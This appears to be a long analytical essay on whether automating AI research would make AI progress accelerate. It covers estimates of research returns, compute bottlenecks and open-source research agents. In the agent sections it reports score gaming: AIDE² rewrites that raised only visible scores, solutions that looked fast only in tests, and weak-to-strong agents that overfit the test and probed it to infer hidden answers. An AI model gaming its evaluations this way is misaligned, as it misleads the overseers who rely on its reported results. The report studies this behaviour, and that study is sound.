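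Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives an example of a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. If output doubles to 40 when inputs double to 400, inputs still grow by 1 percent. If output instead quadruples to 80, inputs grow by 2 percent, and by 4 percent after the next doubling. The number of times output doubles when inputs double is called r, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

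Chan and colleagues write the loop as an equation for software quality, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labor, λ is how strongly progress responds to extra labor, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ ÷ β is above 1.

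### What the estimates of r rest on

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) are wide enough that r could well be below 1 in those subfields.

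Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers in a public database of academic work. They measured results using earlier estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. Those estimates provide only an average rate, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress. Paper counts also miss ideas from neighboring fields. The Transformer, for instance, uses a technique that owes a lot to computer vision.

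They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing gets two thirds of the weight, as they suggest, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this measure leaves out academics, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

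Other problems suggest that the estimates of r are too high. Software and computing power improved together, so some of the progress researchers credit to better software may have required more chips. The average estimate of λ is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either of its parts.

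The newest estimate of r, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is 1.07, close to the threshold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He bases it mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a company can afford. In his model, acceleration requires both that r exceed the threshold and that AI take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

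### From r to a tenfold speedup

Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total if the first takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as a doubling takes now.

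With the same numbers, the equation predicts that software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, which is impossible. The equation must therefore stop working at some point, and nobody knows whether that would happen before or after the tenfold speedup. The calculation also starts from today's pace. A company that had just automated all of its research could have the equivalent of millions of extra researchers, so it might start much faster.

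The result is very sensitive to r. If r were 1.07 and β were 1, a tenfold speedup would take about seven years, and software would have to become nearly 200 trillion times as efficient first. So if r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates but may never come close to an explosion.

AI's improvement of AI probably isn't self-sustaining yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures AI ability with an index that combines many tests, and calculates that progress would sustain itself if each extra point made a company's research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained roughly 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded, and even the fourfold figure is too high, according to the paper. But the gain per point seems to be rising,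 and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

### What a one-off gain is worth

In section four, a critic argued that an advance that saves the field a month brings every later date forward by a month. That argument assumed exponential growth, but it also works when AI improves AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers the general case in which the speed of progress depends only on how good AI currently is:

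dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, a small step dA takes dA ÷ f(A) of time. Adding up these steps gives the time needed to get from level A₁ to a higher level A₂:

T = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₁ to A₂

If an unexpected idea lifts AI straight from A₁ to A₂, progress then continues as it would have after reaching A₂ in the ordinary way, because its speed depends only on the current level. Every later level arrives earlier by T, the time the gain would otherwise have taken, whether r is above or below 1.

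If software efficiency triples every year, a 10 percent gain normally takes ln 1.1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 32 days. An idea that provides the gain at once therefore brings all later progress forward by about 32 days. If progress is ten times as fast, the same gain saves only about three days. While progress is accelerating, the same gain saves less time the later it comes, although each day saved may matter more near onset.

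The 32-day figure depends on how fast efficiency is improving, which is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small models, to tenfold a year, for all the software involved. A 10 percent gain would be worth 86 days of progress at the lowest rate and 15 at the highest. Large ideas still matter a great deal. At the tripling rate, a gain as large as the 352-fold one Gundlach and colleagues attributed to the Transformer would be worth more than five years, and at ten times that rate, about six months.

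These figures also apply only if nobody else would have found the idea. Suppose that AI does all the research, that Chan and colleagues' averages hold, and that a rival would have made the same 10 percent improvement three months later. Research then goes about 4 percent faster for those three months. After that, the only lasting gain is the extra research done in those months, which is worth about three and a half days of progress. So the loop adds something to an early discovery, but very little if someone else would soon have made it.

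### Why automation makes a gain last

If AI supplies the research labor and nothing else changes, the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI is. Until then, most research effort comes from people and chips, and a better algorithm doesn't automatically provide more of either. A one-off gain therefore fades, because researchers have used up an improvement early and must look for harder ones with the same people and chips.

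In Chan and colleagues' equation, if β is 1, close to the average estimate, and research effort grows independently of A, a one-off gain adds a fixed amount to A. As A keeps growing, that amount becomes a smaller share of it. If A triples every year, a 10 percent advantage shrinks to 3.3 percent after one year and 1.1 percent after two. The table shows how many days ahead of schedule AI would be after a 10 percent gain.

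| Source of research effort | Immediately | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and chips, growing on their own schedule | 32 days | 11 days | 4 days |
| AI alone, on a fixed number of chips | 32 days | 32 days | 32 days |

Once AI does the research, a one-off gain still doesn't grow, but it stops fading, because the improved AI supplies enough extra labor to make up for further advances being harder to find. This is a good reason to take accidental acceleration more seriously.

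The true effect will probably fall between the two rows, because companies will keep buying chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If AI's abilities depend on software efficiency multiplied by computing power, the two together improve about 13-fold a year, and a 10 percent software gain brings a given ability forward by about 13 days instead of 32. The speed of progress then depends on the date as well as on the level of AI, because a company that is ahead of schedule in software still has to wait for its next data center.

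But the supply of chips depends partly on software. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power, and AI may also help design and build chips. Forethought roughly estimates a 50 percent chance that automated software research alone would produce accelerating progress, 75 percent if AI also automated chip design, and 90 percent if robots automated chip production too. A software gain would last longer if it led to more chips.

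### Advances that change the loop

Some advances also speed up the research that follows them. If a better way of choosing experiments makes every later step of research 10 percent faster, it cuts the remaining time by about 9 percent, however long that is. It would save about a month and a half of Chan and colleagues' 17 months, or five and a half months if five years remained. An advance of this kind saves more time if it is discovered earlier, even if progress does not otherwise accelerate.

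Raising r has a similar effect. If λ rose from 1.40 to 1.51, r would rise from about 1.4 to 1.5 and the tenfold speedup would take 14 months instead of 17. It is hard to think of a single paper that would raise r this much, since r describes a whole field of research, but easier to imagine one that removes a bottleneck.

In Tadepalli's model, if people must still do some of the tasks, even unlimited AI labor can raise a company's research output only up to a ceiling. With his preferred numbers, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises that ceiling about sixfold. Making AI cheaper to run on tasks it already does won't raise it. A method that let AI judge which results to trust could therefore matter far more than a large saving on routine coding.

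However, removing one bottleneck helps only until the company reaches another. In 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, the limit on acceleration is how quickly AI becomes more efficient, not how quickly it takes over new tasks. He therefore suggests that governments wanting to slow AI focus on efficiency. For a safety researcher who wants to avoid speeding up AI, a method that keeps making models cheaper to run may deserve as much caution as one that gives them new abilities.

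It is hard to predict whether an advance will compound. A tool that makes research agents better at coding might give a one-off gain, or it might also make them better at building the next tool. Researchers can test this directly by letting the improved agents work on their own successors.

### A fixed lead grows in importance

An early gain can also compound by widening the gap between companies. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, 30 days behind. If efficiency triples every year, the rival's software is about 9 percent worse. If progress is ten times as fast, the same 30-day lag leaves the rival behind by a factor of about 2.5. Ord warns that this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

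Suppose one company finds a 10 percent improvement while progress is still slow and keeps it secret, gaining a 32-day lead. If the company is still 32 days ahead when progress is ten times as fast, its 10 percent advantage becomes 1.1^10, or about 2.6-fold. A rival might narrow the gap before then by copying the company's products or hiring its staff.

Publishing an idea that every leading company can use speeds them all up without widening the gap between them, but leaking it to a single company might widen that gap. Someone who cares mainly about which company leads should therefore worry about small leaks even when they hardly change the date of any milestone.

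### Whether experiments need more chips

The most studied objection to a software-driven explosion is that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. But they could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, so labor would partly substitute for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. They estimated how strongly companies responded by using more computing power per researcher, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means one input can readily replace the other, and 0 means companies need the two in fixed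 proportions.

Whitfill and Wu's first model gave 2.58, so labor could largely replace chips. Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, which have become much more expensive. It gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. In that case, AI labor alone couldn't cause an explosion unless ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

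Neither result is reliable. The researchers had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The researchers acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* later estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter much if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

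Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, in which extra labor always helps but helps less if computing power doesn't grow too. This divides r by three, because they give computing two thirds of the weight. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all their other estimates also fall below 1.

Software progress might speed up greatly even if chips are scarce. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which labor and computing power are hard to substitute for each other. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. A commenter thought this setting was too pessimistic, because the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. The essay's author agreed, but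 found the objection less convincing if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both experiments and large training runs. If companies use the saved compute to train larger models, and experiments have to grow with them, researchers can't run any more large experiments than before. Small experiments could get around this limit if their results predicted what works at full scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

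If a chip shortage slowed AI progress, each one-off gain would move AI ahead by more calendar time. At a third of the tripling rate, a 10 percent improvement would move it ahead by about three months. People would have more time to prepare overall, but each accidental advance would take away more of that time.

### Training time, human tasks and data

Training a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times the present pace, the field would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress during a single run, so companies would have to shorten their runs or update models without retraining them. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of AI improving AI the generation time. He shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. This requirement makes the most explosive scenarios less likely, though progress could still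 become extremely fast.

Long runs also make an idea's value less predictable. An idea that arrives the day before a run begins may improve the next model, but a one-day delay may mean waiting three months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that companies may be able to work around both long runs and limited computing power, because better algorithms have repeatedly made training and experiments more efficient.

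There is less evidence on tasks that are hard to automate. Tadepalli uses the lengths of 96 tasks from METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work people still do. This assumes that a task's length is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. But a short decision about which project to pursue could remain difficult long after AI can finish week-long coding tasks.

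AI may also improve some parts of a system much faster than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how this could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. If two processes each use half of a system's computing power, cutting one's use to zero only doubles the system's efficiency. Further progress then depends entirely on the other process, which AI may be much worse at improving.

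A shortage of data could also hold progress back. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the results. AI research shares some of this advantage, because agents can make a change and measure the result. Biology and other fields that depend on slow experiments may benefit much less, so AI could become much better at improving AI before it becomes equally good at other things.

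### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how automation might happen, whether companies would release the resulting models, and what governments should do.

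Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample may exaggerate this concern, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers found ten of them through personal connections and recommendations. A single person categorized the answers, with help from Claude for the figures. The study is therefore better evidence about researchers' reasons than about how many hold each view.

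Participants disagreed most about the path to automation. Those at leading companies mostly thought that steady improvements to existing methods would be enough, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier predictions of failure proved wrong. More skeptical participants replied that companies have to impress investors, so they have reasons to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which makes agreement among company researchers weaker evidence than it looks.

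Participants named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some thought engineers could overcome a computing shortage by scaling up, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. Participants were also divided on "red lines", fixed thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Critics doubted that anyone could define a threshold that was both precise and tied to the actual danger. Almost all participants favored more transparency.

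Some participants named AI completing tasks that take a person 40 hours as a milestone to watch for. By METR's latest measurements, recent models can finish tasks of about that length if the answers are easy to check. This supports the researchers who expected steady progress in carrying out experiments. But 15 of the 25 participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two participants thought AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad.

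## What open-source research agents can do, and whether they bring automation forward

A research agent is an AI system that proposes experiments, runs them and judges the results with little human help. Leading companies use such agents internally, but other teams have published designs and code that anyone can try. A better research agent could speed up AI more than an ordinary algorithmic insight, because its owners can use it in all their later research.

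### A loop that edits one file

The simplest well-known design is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026. In it, a coding agent tries to improve a small language model. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) describes the loop. The agent reads the current code, changes the model's design or training settings, trains the model and checks its score. It keeps changes that improve the score and builds on them. If the score gets worse or the program crashes, it returns to the earlier version and tries something else.

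*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) points out that the agent gets fast, clear feedback because it edits only one file, each training run lasts five minutes, and a program scores the model by how well it predicts text it hasn't trained on. The agent can therefore complete up to 12 experiments an hour without waiting for a person to judge them.

The same restrictions limit what the agent can find. It keeps only changes that immediately improve results, so it rejects any that would help only in combination with another. A five-minute run also can't reveal a benefit that appears mainly in large models, as much of the Transformer's advantage did.

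Min and colleagues tried the approach on a broader problem at Nokia Bell Labs: finding the document that explains how to fix a reported fault in a telephone network. The agents could change the document preparation, the training examples and the model's design. Their best model put a correct document first 34 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for an earlier human-designed system and 38 percent for the company's best system. The work took ten weeks, compared with ten months for the human researchers, and a series of 10 to 20 experiments cost $150 to $200. But the agents mostly tuned settings, and they didn't reliably use the techniques that made the company's best system work, even when the researchers told them what those techniques were.

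### From an idea to a reviewed paper

Researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities built The AI Scientist to automate a whole research project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes its four phases. In the first phase, the system generates ideas within a field that a person chooses, writes an experimental plan for each, and searches the literature so it can drop ideas too similar to existing work.

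Next, it writes and runs the code. It gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it tries many variations and passes the most promising one to the next. It then writes the paper, with charts and references. Finally, a separate program writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

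The team submitted three of these papers to a 2025 workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. This was a real achievement, but the bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. People had also picked out the most promising ideas and papers. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

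The papers scored higher with the automated reviewer when the team put newer models into the same design. This may be the most important result for anyone deciding whether to release such a system, because it means a published agent can become more capable without anyone improving its code.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

Both of these designs leave the agent itself unchanged. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI built AIDE², which instead rewrites the agent's scaffold, the code that surrounds a model and manages its search, memory, tools and checks (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026).

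AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code to improve, a score to raise and a fixed amount of money to spend. It tries many versions of the code and submits one. In the outer loop, a second agent reviews how earlier versions of the research agent performed and rewrites the current one. The system then tests the rewritten agent on a range of AI engineering tasks. If it does better than the current agent, it becomes the version that the outer loop edits next.

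The outer loop uses private test scores that the research agent never sees. This matters because an agent can learn to raise its visible score without finding better solutions. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites improved the visible score.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The seven gains average about 0.011, and differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are within the noise, so some of the rewrites may have been accepted partly by luck. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

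Tests on four other sets of tasks are better evidence, because AIDE² hadn't used them to choose rewrites. The final agent clearly beat the human-built one on programming-contest problems. It also did about twice as well at improving a weather model, though that result comes from three runs of a single task. On two sets of machine learning tasks, it was only slightly ahead.

The most important changes were to the agent's strategy and prompts. The starting agent always built on its best attempt so far and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent switched between five broad strategies and read a short summary of its history instead, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It also cheated less on a separate set of tasks, where the share of solutions that looked fast in the test but were not fast in real use fell from 55 to 32 percent.

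A human-built agent had proposed all the rewrites so far, so the researchers tested whether an improved agent was better at improving agents. They started from the version from step 47 and ran the outer loop six times for 50 steps each. That version proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the human-built agent proposed them in the other three. The average final score was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one, but the runs varied too much to show a real difference, and the team couldn't afford more.

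This is a small version of the question behind r, the returns to research effort. The seven accepted rewrites show that an agent can find improvements to an agent, but they don't show that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. All the runs also ended near 0.78, so the tasks may have left little room for a better agent to show its advantage.

### Nine agents on one alignment problem

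Anthropic's automated researcher looks for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, much as people may one day have to supervise AIs smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

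Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' ability, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and fit their methods to the test. Some trained many versions and kept the one that scored highest by luck. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden correct answers. Methods that worked on the original task also didn't always work on other tasks. The best one succeeded on both mathematics and code, but another succeeded only on mathematics.

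The agents had worked with models of 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The team tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they used the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's initial judgments. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating success on small models as progress at the frontier.

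Without assigned starting directions, the agents also soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions. When each agent got a different, loosely described direction, the group kept exploring more widely, improved faster and ended with a higher score. Assigning directions is therefore an easy way to keep copies of one model from duplicating each other's searches, at least when someone can think of nine different directions.

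### When nobody can write down the score

Apart from the workshop paper, all these successes came on problems where a program could measure progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems without such a measure, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

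One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data has changed in ways that make a model's predictions unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and got six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credits for graphics chips. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. The researchers had to repair a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing, but the agents otherwise did the engineering themselves. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

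Both papers failed badly, with graders giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the ones the human authors first had, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Other AI systems pointed out many of the faults in their reviews that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

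The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days instead of leaving money unspent, but otherwise failed in similar ways.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the team leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing. Since then, developers have released stronger models, and the team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research.

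Even so, the contrast with the weak-to-strong experiment is large. How much it affects when automation begins is less clear, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from open-ended research. The agents that already exist could automate much of the work if most of that progress comes from raising well-defined scores, but they are further from doing so if it depends on noticing that a whole approach has failed.

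### Training the skill into a model

A team can also build research skill into the model itself. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Frontis-MA1* with an open-weight model of 35 billion parameters. They focused on machine learning engineering, the work of building a model that makes good predictions from a given dataset.

The researchers collected 5,758 practice tasks and ran programs that stronger models had written to solve them. From the successful programs, they took 26,259 examples of four basic steps: drafting a solution, improving it, repairing it, and combining two solutions into one. They trained the model to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning, rewarding it most for its best programs rather than for every program that ran.

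They tested the result on 22 old competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. With the same scaffold, the original model did well enough for a medal 39 percent of the time, and the trained one did so 61 percent of the time. A more elaborate scaffold raised the trained model's rate to 71 percent, close to the 73 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol reached in Codex. For each competition, the programs ran for 12 hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. The same training also raised a different 30-billion-parameter model from 35 to 53 percent.

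Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the system is better at optimizing solutions than at judging which ideas deserve attention. It matched the best published result on seven of ten tasks from scientific papers, but Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary coding scaffold did so on all ten.

### How much depends on the scaffold

Srikanth and colleagues attribute a substantial share of an agent's ability to its scaffold. If so, publishing a good scaffold could speed up everyone who uses it. But Wen and colleagues found that prescribing a workflow often made their agents worse, which suggests that a company with a strong model might do better to ignore a published scaffold.

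The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two teams changed different things. Anthropic's failed workflow required agents to propose an idea, plan, write code, run a quick test, train fully and analyze the results, always in that order. Agents then rushed into full experiments when a small test could first have shown that an idea rested on a false assumption. AIDE² mostly changed what the agent keeps in memory and how it divides its attempts between strategies.

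Anthropic's agents also had a lot of supporting code, including a forum, shared storage, ready-made training functions and a scoring service. They did best when they could browse all the shared findings as files instead of querying a database. Both teams got better results by improving the agents' memory and keeping their search broad.

Developers still disagree about what should choose the next experiment. In AIDE², fixed rules choose a strategy based on past scores. Wen and colleagues would leave the choice to the model, because it can read the training logs and see that a good idea failed only because of a bad setting. A rule based only on scores would drop the idea. Their argument is plausible, but their evidence about workflows comes from development runs that they didn't confirm at full scale. Abdelmoneum and colleagues instead built a fixed workflow of 23 specialized agents, and they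 too rely mainly on their experience of building it.

Controlled comparisons show that scaffolds can matter a lot. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) noticed that agents kept rediscovering the same bugs because information about errors wasn't shared between lines of attempts. They added a shared list of known errors and fixes to two open-source agents, AIDE and ML-Master. Yang and colleagues compared OpenMLE-Evo, the scaffold they built for Frontis-MA1, with the older AIRA-Evo and with the general coding scaffolds Codex and Claude Code. The table shows results with the model held fixed.

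| Model | Change of scaffold | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | AIDE, with the shared list added | 22 gold medals in 90 runs | 38 | Au and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | ML-Master, with the shared list added | 18 gold medals in 90 runs | 29 | Au and colleagues |
| Frontis-MA1 | AIRA-Evo to OpenMLE-Evo | Medals 53% of the time | 61% | Yang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code to OpenMLE-Evo | Medals 59% of the time | 67% | Yang and colleagues |
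| MiniMax M3 | Codex to OpenMLE-Evo | Medals 55% of the time | 59% | Yang and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code to OpenMLE-Evo | Medals 59% of the time | 62% | Yang and colleagues |

The last gain is doubtful, because GLM-5.2 won more medals but its average rank against human competitors fell. The Nokia study is an exception to the pattern. Neither the scaffold nor the model made much difference in that study, and an open-weight model without hints did better than a team of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that had hints.

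### Whether newer models absorb what scaffolds add

None of the comparisons in the table used one of the strongest models, but Srikanth and colleagues did test their final agent with Claude Fable 5. On Kaggle competitions, the final scaffold made no clear difference to its results, which suggests that a strong model can do without some of a scaffold's help. On programming-contest problems, all three models they tested improved. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, scored higher in the final scaffold (1,858) than Fable 5 did in the starting one (1,796).

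On those problems, improving the scaffold raised performance more than switching from a cheap model to a leading one. But the starting scaffold had an obvious flaw. It put so much history into its prompts that 48 of its runs in this comparison ended early because the text no longer fit into the model's working memory. Fixing a flaw like that helps only once, and most professional scaffolds don't have it.

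Frontis-MA1 shows that a model can learn part of what a scaffold would otherwise supply. The trained model won medals 53 percent of the time in the older scaffold, compared with 39 percent for the original model in the newer one. The trained model had learned how to repair and improve a program, but it still benefited from code that decided which program to work on next, and switching to the newer scaffold raised its medal rate by eight points.

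For open-ended research, the scaffold seems to matter less than the model's judgment. After the first trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve their scaffold, but this helped little. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example, which was one of the faults it was supposed to fix. Letting the agents reason longer improved the papers, but not nearly enough.

So newer models probably stop needing fixes for specific weaknesses, such as forgotten bugs or badly organized prompts, sooner than they stop needing help managing a long search. A direct test would give three successive models from one developer the same budget and run each in a minimal loop, the developer's own scaffold, and a specialized scaffold such as the final AIDE² agent. The AIDE² loop should also adapt that specialized scaffold to each model, because one tuned for Gemini 3 Flash may not suit a stronger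 model. The tasks should include automatically scored problems and unpublished research questions.

Published scaffolds would soon lose their value if the specialized scaffold's advantage shrank with each new model, even after adaptation. If the advantage stayed the same, people could carry the gain from one generation of models to the next, and a good scaffold would be a much more serious capability externality. Au and colleagues estimate that repeating their study on a leading model would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a university but very little for an AI company.

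### What anyone can download

The published systems differ in how much they give away and how much computing power they need.

| System | What is public | What it took to run |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Code | Five minutes on one graphics chip per experiment |
| The AI Scientist | Code for two versions, under the Apache 2.0 license | From several hours to more than 15 per paper, for the more open-ended version |
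| AIDE² | The algorithm and a description of the final agent; the original AIDE is open source | Eight days to test 99 rewrites |
| Automated weak-to-strong researcher | Code, data and the human-tuned methods | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 |
| Frontis-MA1 | Model weights, training code and scaffold; full data for 1,415 of the 5,758 tasks | 12 hours on one gaming card per competition, not counting training |

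The Apache license lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the required notices. But license terms do little to limit acceleration, because a company that understands a design can write its own version. The description of AIDE² may therefore be nearly as useful to a skilled team as its code would be.

Releasing research agents as open source could speed up the automation of AI research. Leading companies could adopt the designs, smaller developers could use them to catch up, and public runs could produce data and ideas that everyone can use.

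### Leading companies

The leading companies, which have the most influence on when onset arrives, probably need published scaffolds least. They already have better models than the public has, their own scaffolds, and staff who work on research agents full time. Many of the ideas in AIDE² are also old. For instance, its rule for choosing between strategies comes from a 2002 paper.

If a published scaffold makes a company's agents 10 percent more productive two months before its staff would have found the same improvements, the company gains at most about six days of progress, which is still a large effect for one publication.

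A leading company might learn more from the experiment that Weco couldn't afford to finish. It has enough chips to run the outer loop many more times, with a stronger model and harder tasks. It could find out whether improved agents are better at improving agents, and keep the answer to itself. It would have learned from Weco's paper which experiment to run and how to stop the agents from gaming their scores. But any company that wants to automate AI research would eventually think of testing this, so the paper probably saves it little time.

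### Smaller groups and open-weight developers

Smaller groups gain more because they have fewer engineers and less access to strong models. With Frontis-MA1, a university team can do machine learning engineering nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, on equipment the team may already own. Min and colleagues could run the open-weight model in their study on their own machines, without paying a model provider.

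That doesn't let a small group build a leading model. A five-minute experiment can run on one chip, but testing whether its result holds at large scale requires many. Open-weight developers that already have large computing clusters are therefore best placed to use these tools for frontier AI. Some of them may not need the help. Moonshot's Kimi K3, working in Claude Code, won medals 73 percent of the time in the same Kaggle competitions, as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Frontis recipe is more useful to developers who can't train or run such a large model.

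When followers catch up, automation doesn't necessarily start earlier, but the leader has less room to slow down. Open-source agents seem most likely to matter in this way, and the effect might not show up at all in the date automation starts.

Independent safety researchers can copy Anthropic's weak-to-strong setup and use it to study alignment, and many research grants could cover the $18,000 cost. So far, the agents work best on problems that can be scored automatically, and AI companies have far more of these than safety researchers do. The release may therefore help capabilities research more than safety research, even though Wen and colleagues built the system for safety.

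### What public runs leave behind

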